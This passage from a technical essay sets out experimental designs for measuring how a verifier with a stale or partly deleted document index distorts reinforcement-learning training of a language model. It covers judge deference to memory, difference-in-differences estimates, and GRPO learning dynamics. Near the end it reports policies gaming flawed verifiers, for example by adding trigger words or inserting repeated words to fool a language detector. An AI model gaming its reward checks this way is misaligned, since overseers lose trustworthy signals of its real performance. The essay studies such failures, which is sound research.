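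| Judge | SciQ, random: accepts the true answer | SciQ, random: accepts the matching false answer | NQ-Open, plausible: accepts the true answer | NQ-Open, plausible: accepts the matching false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9% | 47.1% | 26.6% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.9% | 30.3% | 12.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% | 3.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 25.4% | 94.4% | 6.2% | 99.3% |
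| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% | 3.0% | 99.6% |

Suppose a deletion leaves only the previous mayor's page and the verifier behaves like these judges. The plausible replacements are the closer comparison, because a former mayor is a believable answer. All five judges would usually reward the old name over the new one, as the experiment requires, but Qwen-2.5-72B would still accept the true answer about a quarter of the time. With random replacements, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B accepted the true answer more often than the false one, so training would still reward the truth more often. GPT-4o rejected both about equally often. Equal rewards cancel out in GRPO, so a verifier like this would produce little training signal.

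Two further results suggest that memory causes the problem. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own answer as the reference on questions where it differed from the dataset's, almost all the loss of accuracy disappeared. In FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change, judges overruled the reference more often on stable facts than on fast-changing ones. This is a particular problem for deletion experiments, because they usually target facts that have been true for years, whereas natural gaps consist of recent facts that the verifier's model may never have learned.

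The evidence conflicts on which kind of deletion makes the verifier more likely to answer from memory. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested models that label texts about public figures. The models followed the text when it contradicted their memory, and fell back on memory when it didn't contain the answer. By that result, the verifier should rely on its documents more when it finds the older page about the previous mayor than when it finds nothing that answers the question. Lee and colleagues found that judges often failed when the reference answer directly contradicted their memory, but those judges saw only a bare answer, which may be less persuasive than a passage of text. Retrieved pages about a former mayor are closer to the passages in *When the Text Is Silent*, but a researcher should test this on the verifier in question before relying on it.

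Instructions only partly help. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference, its accuracy on SciQ with random replacements fell by 34.1 points instead of 48.7. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, although this helped with plausible replacements.

Changing the facts or the verifier may work better. A researcher could choose facts that the policy can recall but the verifier's model can't, such as the mayors of small towns, or use a verifier whose training data ends before the handover. In *When the Text Is Silent*, models relied on memory only when they recognized the person, so a program could also replace the names of the city and both mayors with invented ones throughout the verifier's input. The policy would still receive and output the real names. The replacements have to be consistent across the question, the answer and the passages,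 and they should also be made for controls, so that the two groups differ only in their documents.

### When the surviving record is incomplete

Models can also rely too heavily on a supplied record. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check whether answers cited documents that were still in force. They used RFCs, the Internet Engineering Task Force's numbered standards documents, whose publisher records which ones replaced others. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old document. They gave the judges the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement.

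In some conditions, the judges also saw a line from a record of replacements. Shah and colleagues deleted half the links from this record, so for 24 of the wrong answers it listed the old document as "in force". They then varied how they presented the line. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labeled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
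|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than without it, and they usually accepted the wrong answer without objection. Even with the literally true wording "no replacement recorded", they still missed most of the errors they had caught without the record. A second random choice of deleted links gave the same pattern. Shah and colleagues can't say why the judges deferred to the record, and relying on an official-looking lookup is not unreasonable.

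The same thing could happen after a partial deletion. Suppose a researcher removes the newer pages about the mayor but misses a news report about the first months of her term. The verifier might accept her name based on that report. But if the index also has an old table of mayors that ends with her predecessor and the words "2019–present", the verifier may rely on the table and reject her. Correct answers about two cities could therefore receive different rewards after equally thorough deletions, because only one city has such a table. A warning in the verifier's prompt that the documents may be incomplete could also remove many of the wrong rejections that the experiment needs, so the prompt's wording should stay the same for every index.

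Shah and colleagues also wrote correct answers that a careless judge would reject, which are useful for testing a verifier. A *date control* cites the old document but asks about a date before the replacement. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 wrong answers but also objected to 43 of the 48 date controls, because it was rejecting old citations whatever the date. A *decoy* cites an old document that a newer one has amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 decoys from the documents alone and none with the incomplete record, which was correct about the decoys. With the warning, it again flagged 8, apparently because the warning led it to rely on the documents again and repeat its earlier mistakes.

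In the mayor example, the date control is a question about who was mayor in 2021, with the previous mayor as the answer. The verifier should accept that answer before and after the deletion. A decoy could be a city that recently appointed a new deputy mayor but kept its mayor.

### Checks before training

The checks should use the verifier that will give the rewards, with the same language model, prompt and search settings. For each question, the researcher prepares a fixed set of answers: the true name, the previous holder's name, an invented name, an abstention and a date control. The set should also include some of the policy's own answers, because their wording may affect what the verifier retrieves.

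The researcher runs every question and answer through the reduced index and checks that none of the retrieved passages states or implies the true answer. If an older document is supposed to remain, it should appear among the results, because a contradicting page has no effect if the verifier never retrieves it. The full index should still return the deleted passages, which confirms that the search works. Saved search results and second indexes need the same check, as Munin's overlooked passage index shows.

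The verifier scores the fixed answers about the deleted facts with the full index, with the reduced index and with no documents. Under a support rule, the true name should pass with the full index and fail with the reduced one. Under a contradiction rule, it should fail only if a contradicting document remains. The run without documents tests whether the verifier's model remembers the fact. If the verifier treats the true name and the invented name differently in that run, its model has probably recognized the true one. The size of the change between the full and reduced indexes also matters. If the verifier accepts the true name 95 percent of the time with the full index and 60 percent with the reduced one, only about a third of the rewards for correct answers have changed, and a training run that shows no effect would be weak evidence about the effect of a complete gap.

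**Verdicts on other facts.** The verifier should give the same verdicts with both indexes on answers about facts whose documents were not deleted. The most informative of these answers are about other facts from the same pages, such as the city's population, and about people with similar names. Some verdicts will change by chance, so the researcher should also score the answers twice with the full index and use the disagreement between those two runs as a baseline. Fischer and colleagues found differences of up to 3.5 percentage points between repeated runs on 199 questions.

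Some questions will fail these checks, usually because the verifier's model can answer them without the documents. Dropping these questions only from the group that loses its documents would leave that group with facts that are more obscure than the controls. The researcher should therefore try the deletion on every candidate question, discard those that fail, and only then choose at random which of the remaining facts will lose their documents during training.

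## What makes the comparison causal

If a coin flip determines which facts lose their documents, the two groups of facts should be alike before training. To learn how the policy would have answered if the verifier had scored the affected facts correctly, a researcher also trains a second copy of the policy with a fresh verifier. The fresh verifier has the same language model and prompt but a complete, current index. The two training conditions are the arms of the experiment.

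### The effect and the error rate

For a question $i$, let $Y_i(\text{stale})$ be the probability that the policy gives the true answer after training with the stale verifier, and $Y_i(\text{fresh})$ the same probability after training with the fresh one. If $A$ is the set of affected facts, the effect of the stale verifier is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \mathbb{E}\left[Y_i(\text{stale}) - Y_i(\text{fresh})\right]$$

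where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the chance elements of training, such as which answers the policy happens to sample. A value of −0.2 means that the policy gives 20 fewer true answers per 100 than it would have given after training with the fresh verifier. For a deletion experiment, the reduced index takes the place of the stale one. The policy may replace the lost answers with stale ones, abstentions or something else, and a full analysis has to count these separately.

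A researcher can copy a model and train both copies from the same starting point, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. The copies will still differ by chance, so a single pair of runs can mislead. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, point out that averaging over many runs measures the effect of a training procedure, while following one run measures what happened to a particular model. Whether factuality rewards punish correct answers is a question about the procedure, so answering it requires averaging over many runs.

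The rate of wrong rejections is much easier to measure because it requires no training. The researcher has the stale verifier score true answers and counts how many it rejects. But this rate can be very different from the effect. If the policy names the new mayor in every sample, the verifier can reject every answer without changing the policy, because equal rewards cancel out in GRPO. The effect can also be large on questions the verifier never scored, if the policy learned a general habit from the scored ones. A high rate of wrong rejections shows that the reward is wrong, but finding out whether it does damage requires comparing trained policies.

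The set $A$ therefore needs a precise definition before training starts. The effect on training questions includes the direct influence of each wrong verdict, while the effect on held-out questions comes entirely from generalization. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, make the same distinction for models that learn to predict research topics. They want the papers that determine the reward kept separate from those used for evaluation, and they warn that choosing a model with an earlier training cutoff is not enough.

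### Earlier natural experiments with cutoff dates

Researchers first used cutoff dates in this way to study contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) treated the September 2021 cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as a natural experiment. The programming site Codeforces had published problems steadily since 2010, so the cutoff split them into 6,738 that the models had probably seen and 1,378 that they probably hadn't.

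A lower score on the newer problems would have been weak evidence, since those problems might be harder. Roberts and colleagues looked at how often each problem appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For problems from before the cutoff, each unit increase in the logarithm of that count was associated with 4.5 percent higher odds that GPT-4's code passed a test. For problems from after the cutoff, the association was zero to three decimal places. Popularity helped only for problems that could have been in the model's training data, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

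The same idea works for a stale verifier. If outdated documents cause the loss of correct answers, that loss should grow with the number of pages that support the old answer, but only for facts that changed after the snapshot date.

Roberts and colleagues also ran into most of the difficulties that come with using a cutoff date. GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. The problems also changed, and the median length of the public test inputs rose from 18 to 38 characters after the cutoff. On their other source, the mathematics site Project Euler, neither model solved any problem from after the cutoff, so the data there can't show whether popularity still mattered. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that some unobserved factor might influence both exposure and performance.

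Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, show that comparisons by date can be badly unreliable when they compare different models. They sorted models by whether their training could have included a given benchmark. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no unexposed models. With 69 models, the unexposed group consisted of a few old, weak ones. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the logistic regression coefficient for exposure was +1.724 with one way of averaging over the questions and −0.777 with another. A real effect should not change sign with the averaging method. The estimate was stable, at +0.248, only when they used a benchmark from the middle of the models' date range, where the exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

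For their main analysis, Xiao and Cheng compared each model's performance on two versions of each question, the original wording and a paraphrase, instead of comparing models with each other. A model that has memorized a question does better on the original. But on one benchmark, clean models also did about 21 points better on the original wording, so Xiao and Cheng subtracted a clean model's gap from every other gap. After this correction, the effect was 18.7 points for models that another team had deliberately trained on test questions, and −1.2 points for models that the same team had trained only on legitimate material.

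To isolate the effect of the fact-checker's copy of Wikipedia, an experiment has to start both training runs from the same model and give them the same questions. If it instead compared two published models, one trained against an old copy and one against a recent copy, the newer model would probably also have more capable pretraining and a later knowledge cutoff. No set of questions could separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the copy.

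### Difference-in-differences

Training changes a policy's answers for many reasons besides wrong verdicts. For example, the policy may learn to answer more briefly, which could raise or lower its score on every kind of fact. *Difference-in-differences*, a method from economics, removes such shared changes by subtracting the change in an untreated group from the change in the treated group.

Lesci and colleagues used it to measure how much a language model memorizes. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers published the training data, its order and many intermediate versions of each model. For a batch of text that a model trained on at step $g$, they took the average log-likelihood just before that step and again at a later step $c$. They then subtracted the change over the same period for validation text, which the model never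 trained on:

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left(\overline{Y}_c(g) - \overline{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\overline{Y}_c(\infty) - \overline{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right)$$

$\overline{Y}$ is the average for a group of texts, and $\infty$ stands for the texts the model never trained on. On 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences, the method showed stronger and longer-lasting memorization in larger models. The smallest model showed no detectable memorization of a batch once training had moved on to later ones.

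The result is a causal effect under two assumptions. *No anticipation* means that the treatment has no effect before it happens, which holds here if the researcher measures the baseline before the first update. *Parallel trends* means that, without the treatment, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average, though they may start at different levels. This second assumption is plausible for Pythia because the order of its training data was random. With dated facts, such as which cities changed their mayor, the groups are not random, so the assumption needs other support.

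### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The stale arm uses an index from January, and the fresh arm uses a current one. The affected facts are about mayors who took office after January, and the controls are about mayors who could have been replaced since then but weren't.

| Arm | Facts | True answers before | True answers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Affected | 60% | 38% | −22 |
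| Stale | Controls | 60% | 63% | +3 |
| Fresh | Affected | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| Fresh | Controls | 60% | 64% | +4 |

In the stale arm, the difference-in-differences is −22 − 3 = −25 points. In the fresh arm, it is 2 − 4 = −2 points. Subtracting the fresh-arm figure from the stale-arm figure gives an estimate of −23 points.

Parallel trends doesn't quite hold. In the fresh arm, where the verdicts were correct, the affected facts still gained two points less than the controls, perhaps because the policy had learned them less firmly. With only the stale arm, a researcher would have attributed those two points to the verifier. Economists call the full calculation a triple difference. *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (2023) describes it as a "primary" difference-in-differences minus a "placebo" one, which has the same structure but no treatment. This calculation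 allows the affected facts and the controls to follow different trends, as long as the gap between those trends would have been the same in both arms.

That condition fails if the arms differ in anything besides the missing facts. A current copy of Wikipedia also has longer articles than a January copy, and the pages of cities with a recent election may have grown the most. The fresh verifier would then have better evidence about those cities beyond the missing facts. According to *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026), a triple difference can still be biased when the sources of diverging trends differ between its two comparisons. A researcher can avoid this by copying the January index and updating only the passages about the affected facts.

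The results should also include the simple difference between the arms after training. The policy gives the true answer to 38 percent of the affected questions in the stale arm and 62 percent in the fresh arm, a difference of −24 points. If the verifiers were assigned to the copies at random, this difference estimates $\tau$ without any controls. The triple difference is −23 points because the controls also ended one point lower in the stale arm. Subtracting that point improves the estimate if it came from a chance difference between the runs, but hides part of the effect if it came from damage that spread from the affected facts to the controls. Reporting both figures shows how much the estimate depends on which explanation is right.

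Both figures differ from the loss since the policy's starting point. If the share of true answers fell from 60 to 50 percent in the stale arm and rose from 60 to 75 percent in the fresh arm, the effect would be −25 points. Of these, 10 would be correct answers the policy used to give, and 15 would be improvement it missed. The difference matters most for half-known facts, on which correct rewards can teach the policy a lot.

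### Starting levels and scales

The example avoids a complication because all four groups start at 60 percent. Suppose instead that the affected facts go from 60 to 70 percent in some run and the controls from 90 to 93 percent. The trends are far from parallel in percentage points, at +10 and +3, but nearly parallel in log-odds, since both groups' odds of a true answer rise by a factor of about 1.5. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that the assumption holds on every such scale only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes and not just the mean. This is a demanding condition, and *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) names random assignment as the most prominent case that meets it. With dated facts, the practical remedy is to choose controls with about the same starting accuracy and to check that the result holds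 in log-odds as well as in percentages.

If the two groups contain different kinds of fact, the researcher also has to reweight the controls before comparing the groups. This would happen if, for example, the affected facts were mostly about football clubs and the controls mostly about mayors. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025) warn in *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* that subtracting one difference-in-differences from another is generally invalid when the comparison needs this kind of adjustment. This is less of a problem here than in most economic data, because both arms answer the same questions and can use the same weights. Pairing each affected fact with a control of the same kind avoids most of the problem.

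### Recent facts and changeable facts

The fresh arm controls for the possibility that any training erodes recent, rarer facts more than old ones, because it puts the same facts through the same amount of training. But it doesn't make the result general, since wrong rewards may change the policy's answer on a weakly known fact and not on a well-known one. In that case, an effect of −23 points on mayors who took office in March would be correct for those mayors but wouldn't reliably predict the effect on facts the policy has seen thousands of times.

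Facts that changed also differ in other ways from facts that didn't. A city with a new mayor has usually had an election, which brings more news coverage and leaves at least two names that the policy could confuse. Using facts that changed shortly before the snapshot as controls helps account for these differences. A mayor who took office in December also has a predecessor, but the January index already has the right name.

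These earlier changes also allow a test with a made-up date. The researcher pretends that the index froze in November, treats the December mayors as affected and the October mayors as controls, and repeats the calculation. Since the January index is correct about both groups, the estimate should be close to zero. A clearly negative estimate would mean that recency or change itself produces an apparent effect.

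### Uncertain dates

A reported date can be wrong by weeks, and a page may be older or newer than its index. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, shows how to check whether such errors affect the result. Douven asked 15 models for probability estimates on resolved questions from a prediction market. The smaller, locally run models had 35.8 percent more error than the large cloud models on the original set of 208 questions, but only 8.9 percent more on 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. Much of the apparent difference in ability therefore came from answers that the larger models could have seen in training. Because the cutoffs were approximate, Douven repeated the analysis with all of them shifted a month earlier and then a month later. The gap stayed near 36 percent on the full original set, and near 13 percent on the questions in that set that resolved after every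 cutoff.

For a stale verifier, a researcher can shift the snapshot date in the same way, or leave out facts that changed within a few weeks of it. A better option is to check the verdicts and count a fact as affected if the stale verifier scores the old answer above the true one, regardless of the dates. The researcher has to check every candidate before training, because dropping facts after seeing the results would bias the estimate. The check also catches facts from after the snapshot date that the verifier's language model has already learned.

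Sorting facts by date alone puts some in the affected group by mistake, which shrinks the estimated effect. Suppose the stale verifier scores the old answer higher for only 80 percent of the facts in that group, and training has no effect on the other 20 percent. An average effect of −23 points then implies an effect of −23/0.8, or about −29 points, on the facts whose rewards were reversed.

### Spillover between questions

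The calculation so far assumes that the verdict on one question changes only the answer to that question. This is often false for language models. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found that training a 1-billion-parameter model on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised its accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

Spillover can be larger than the effect under study. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on a document once changes a model. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one from each pair at random to replace part of the training data in a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model. For comparison, they used a model that the original developers had already released, trained on the same data in the same order without the replacements.

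Scientific papers from arXiv that were in the training data gained 0.0232 more in average log-likelihood per token than their partners, which were held out of training. But the partners also gained 0.0421 over the unmodified model, because the model had become better at predicting arXiv papers in general. This general improvement was almost twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper. If Banaei and colleagues had compared the two models without the held-out partners, their overall estimate would have been about twice as high.

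They treated the shared gain as a nuisance to subtract, but with a stale verifier it may be the most important part of the effect. A policy that has lost reward for naming new mayors may start answering as of January on every topic, even about facts that never came up in training. Subtracting everything the groups have in common would remove this change.

This is why a researcher has to assign whole training runs to the arms. A single run in which the stale verifier scores a random half of the questions and the fresh verifier scores the rest would take less compute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this run ends with 45 percent true answers on the half with stale scores and 55 percent on the other half, while a separate run with only fresh scores ends with 62 percent on both. Comparing the halves of the single run would suggest an effect of −10 points. The separate run shows that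 the stale scores also lowered the result on the other half by 7 points, because the policy applied what it had learned to all the questions.

Controls that differ in how closely they relate to the target questions can show how far the damage has spread. *Three's a crowd* (2026), which adapts the triple difference to spillover, distinguishes the target group from groups that the treatment may reach indirectly and from "pure control groups" that it can't reach. In the mayor example, the effect is likely to spread to questions about mayors who stayed in office, but probably not to questions about the dates of medieval battles. If answers about the battles change equally in both arms but answers about those mayors are worse in the stale arm, the difference estimates the spillover onto the mayor questions.

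Bordt and Pawelczyk describe a way to check for spillover in advance that takes little compute. They train a copy of the model for a few more steps with only one experiment's modification, then measure the outcomes of all the other experiments. They detected no influence among ten experiments in one training run, but they advise care when two experiments target similar behaviour. Training briefly with stale scores for mayors only, then asking the model about football clubs, company heads and history, would show which topics are safe to use as controls.

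### How many runs are enough

When whole runs are the unit of analysis, thousands of questions can't make up for having only two runs. For example, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared how four American and four Chinese models respond to political and other sensitive prompts, and found a difference-in-differences of 18.4 points based on 924 answers. That figure would look secure if every answer were treated as independent. But when the study recalculated it for all 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four, almost a quarter of the divisions gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). Without the two most permissive American models, the figure fell to −0.9.

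The same test sets a minimum number of runs per arm for a stale-verifier experiment. With three runs per arm, there are 20 ways to assign the six runs to the arms, so even perfect separation between the arms can't give a one-sided p-value below 0.05. With four runs per arm, the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

Pairing the runs can make the estimated effect more precise. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small GPT-2 models, eight in each of four conditions. The four models with the same random seed were identical up to step 200, when three of them received different text in one row of a batch. Comparing models within each seed removed most of the chance variation. For a factuality reward, the two runs in each pair would share the starting policy, question order and random seed, and differ only in the index. The pairing would be less exact, because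 after the first update the two copies write different answers and so train on different text. Suppose four such pairs give effects of −23, −15, −30 and −24 points. The mean is −23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −33 to −13. The interval is calculated from the four effects, regardless of how many questions each run answers.

Speck and Shepard's results also show that the time of measurement matters. Fifty steps after a model had seen a new passage once, it predicted the passage measurably better in all eight seeds. By the end of training, they could no longer detect the difference. Banaei and colleagues found the same kind of fading, with documents from the first 4,000 updates keeping at most 21 percent of their peak effect. A stale verifier keeps repeating its errors, so its effect may not fade this way during training. But an effect of zero at the final step could still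 hide an earlier loss, particularly if the affected questions came up early. The researcher should test the policy at several points and decide beforehand which one counts as the main result.

### Dated facts and random deletions

A researcher who trains both arms can randomly assign the stale verifier to one copy of the model, which makes the comparison between the arms an ordinary experiment. This holds even if dates determine which facts the stale verifier affects, and therefore which facts the experiment is about. A study with no fresh arm, such as one of a published model that another team trained against an old index, has to base its whole causal argument on the dates. It has to rely on parallel trends between changed and unchanged facts, and can do little more than suggest a cause.

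| | Dated facts | Random deletions |
|---|---|---|
| What decides which facts are affected | When events happened | A coin flip within matched pairs |
| Facts available | Recent changes that the policy knows | Any facts the policy knows that pass the checks on the verifier |
| Pattern of errors | Everything stops at one date | Scattered over the chosen facts |
| Main doubt | Affected facts may differ from the controls | Real indexes may not fail this way |

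An experiment with a fresh arm can use dated facts to measure how many correct answers a policy loses when its verifier's index is, say, six months old, which is the figure a developer needs. It can't show whether the same wrong verdicts would do as much damage to older, better-known facts, because every affected fact is recent.

A researcher can answer that question by deleting the documents for a random half of the facts in one run and for the other half in a second run. Each fact is then affected in one run and a control in the other, so differences between facts cancel out. A third run with the complete index is still needed to detect damage that spreads to both halves. The researcher can also vary how many facts lose their documents and see whether the loss of correct answers grows accordingly.

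Random deletions are artificial in another way besides the choice of documents, because they give the policy no single rule to learn. A policy can match the errors of a stale index by answering as of January, but it could only learn the errors from random deletions one fact at a time, or adopt a broad habit such as avoiding names. If a stale index lowers accuracy on held-out facts and random deletions affect only the training questions, the two results don't contradict each other. The policy trained with the stale index probably learned the date. The researcher could test this by deleting documents according to a rule, such as everything about mayors who took office after 2022, and checking whether accuracy now also falls on held-out mayors.

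Agreement between the two designs is valuable because their weaknesses differ. Recency can't explain a loss in the deletion experiment, which uses randomly chosen old facts, and an unnatural index can't explain a loss in the stale-index experiment, which uses an ordinary January copy of Wikipedia. Comparing the sizes of the losses requires adjusting for the share of rewards each design reversed. If the stale index reversed the rewards for 80 percent of its affected facts and produced a 23-point loss, while the deletions reversed 40 percent and produced a 12-point loss, the effects per reversed fact would be about −29 and −30 points, which agree closely. Agreement wouldn't rule out errors common to both experiments. They would probably use the same policy, reward rule and verifier model, and if the program that marks the final answers has an outdated answer key, it will be wrong in both.

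## What training does with wrong rejections

We can work out a single GRPO update by hand to see what a wrong rejection encourages as well as discourages. A whole training run is harder to predict because the policy may find another answer that the verifier accepts, and may apply what it learns on one question to others.

### One update on a replaced fact

Suppose the policy samples eight answers to the mayor question. Five name the new mayor, two name the old one, and one is "I don't know". The January index contradicts the new name, so under the contradiction rule the five true answers earn 0 and the other three earn 1. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each true answer gets an advantage of −0.375/0.484, or −0.77, and each of the others gets 0.625/0.484, or +1.29.

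The same eight answers get different advantages under the support rule or with a current index:

| Rule and index | True answers (5) | Stale answers (2) | Abstention (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction rule, January index | −0.77 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Support rule, January index | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Contradiction rule, current index | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Support rule, current index | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |

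With the January index, both rules encourage the old mayor's name and discourage the new mayor's. The contradiction rule also encourages the abstention, while the support rule discourages it as strongly as it discourages a true answer.

We can model the policy as a choice among naming the new mayor, naming the old mayor and abstaining, with probabilities of 62.5, 25 and 12.5 percent to match the sample. Each option has a logit, a score that the softmax function converts into a probability. The update changes an option's logit by the step size times the sum of its advantages, divided by eight. With a step size of 0.1, the logit for the new mayor falls by 0.048, while the logits for the old mayor and the abstention rise by 0.032 and 0.016. The new probabilities are 60.7, 26.3 and 13.0 percent. If every later sample matched the current probabilities, the probability of naming the new mayor would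 fall below 50 percent after about seven updates.

A real training run usually repeats a question only a few times, and a language model's parameters affect many answers at once. A large change in the answer to one question would therefore have to come mostly from updates on similar questions.

### One update on a new fact

Now suppose the question is who designed the bridge that the city announced in April, and the policy gives seven names and abstains once. All eight answers earn a reward of 1 under the contradiction rule, so the policy learns nothing from the question.

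If the reward instead penalizes missing evidence, giving −1 to an unsupported answer and 0 to an abstention, the mean is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Each of the seven names gets an advantage of −0.38, even if all of them are correct, and the abstention gets +2.65.

The abstention gets such a large advantage because it is rare in the group. A policy that abstains in 2 percent of its samples will produce at least one abstention in about 15 percent of groups of eight, and each of those groups strongly reinforces abstaining. After training on many questions about new facts, the policy might abstain on anything recent, including facts it knows well.

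### When learning reverses

*Youden's J* combines both kinds of verifier error in one number. It is the true-positive rate, the share of true answers that the verifier accepts, minus the false-positive rate, the share of false answers that it accepts:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, a coin flip has a J of 0, and a verifier that accepts only false answers, and all of them, has a J of −1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show how J determines the direction of learning under GRPO. For one prompt with rewards of 0 and 1, the expected advantages of true and false answers differ by

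$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{true}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{false}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p$ is the probability of a false answer and $\eta$ the learning rate, then in the simplest version of their model $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When J is above zero, false answers become rarer, and a lower J only slows this down. When J is zero, their frequency does not change systematically. When J is below zero, false answers become more common and eventually replace the true ones.

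Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly flipping some verdicts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, and the switch from rising to falling happened close to J = 0.

For a replaced fact, a verifier that follows the January index rejects every true answer, so the true-positive rate is 0. It accepts false answers that name the old mayor and rejects those that give any other name, because its pages contradict them too. The false-positive rate is therefore the share of wrong answers that are stale, and J is the negative of that share. If two of three wrong answers name the old mayor and the third is invented, J is −0.67. J can't be positive, and it reaches zero only if the policy never gives the stale answer. This count excludes abstentions because they are neither true nor false,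 although the contradiction rule rewards them too.

Real verifiers don't follow their documents perfectly. When Lee and colleagues gave judges false but plausible reference answers, J was −0.97 for GPT-5 and −0.68 for GPT-4o, calculated from the acceptance rates reported earlier. With random false references on school science questions, J was +0.30 for Qwen-2.5-72B.

J can be high over a whole training set but strongly negative on some of its questions. Suppose 3 percent of the questions are about replaced facts, and the policy is right equally often on these and on the rest. On ordinary questions the verifier accepts 90 percent of true answers and 10 percent of false ones, for a J of 0.80. On the replaced facts it accepts no true answers and 90 percent of false ones, for a J of −0.90. The overall acceptance rates are 87.3 percent for true answers and 12.4 percent for false ones, for a J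 of 0.75. A developer would see a slightly worse verifier. But GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so the direct effect of training is to make the policy worse on the 3 percent of questions about replaced facts.

The model also roughly predicts on which facts the policy's accuracy would fall fastest. If the verifier accepts every answer except the true one, accuracy falls at a rate proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, which is greatest when the policy is right half the time. For a fact the policy gets right 95 percent of the time, the initial rate is about a twelfth of that maximum. Accuracy on such a fact takes 2.75 times as long to fall to 50 percent as it does on a fact that starts at 80 percent.

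In a version with several acceptable answers, Rad and colleagues find that the one with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the others. They derived this for correct answers, but the derivation depends only on which answers earn the reward. Under the contradiction rule, the policy should therefore end up either naming the old mayor or abstaining, whichever it did more often at first. An experimenter can check this prediction against the policy's answers from before training.

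Updating the index later may not undo the damage. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the policy still produces, and a name it gives 1 percent of the time appears in fewer than 8 percent of groups of eight samples.

These predictions treat each prompt separately and ignore most of a language model's complexity. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers* and found that J often predicts the direction of training but not always the outcome. In one experiment they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40 percent of questions flipped, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent flipped, where a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Wrong acceptances also did more damage than wrong rejections at the same J.

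### Rejections that the policy can avoid

A verifier with a stale index makes the same mistake every time, so its errors, unlike random flips, have a pattern that a policy can learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied patterned errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding them to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was decimal arithmetic, with problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew which answers were right. They trained two base models for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 new problems per step, then tested them on 500 other problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

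| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10 percent of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
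| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Wrong rejections mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a certain formula marker, the models stopped using the marker and then learned arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only caused a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

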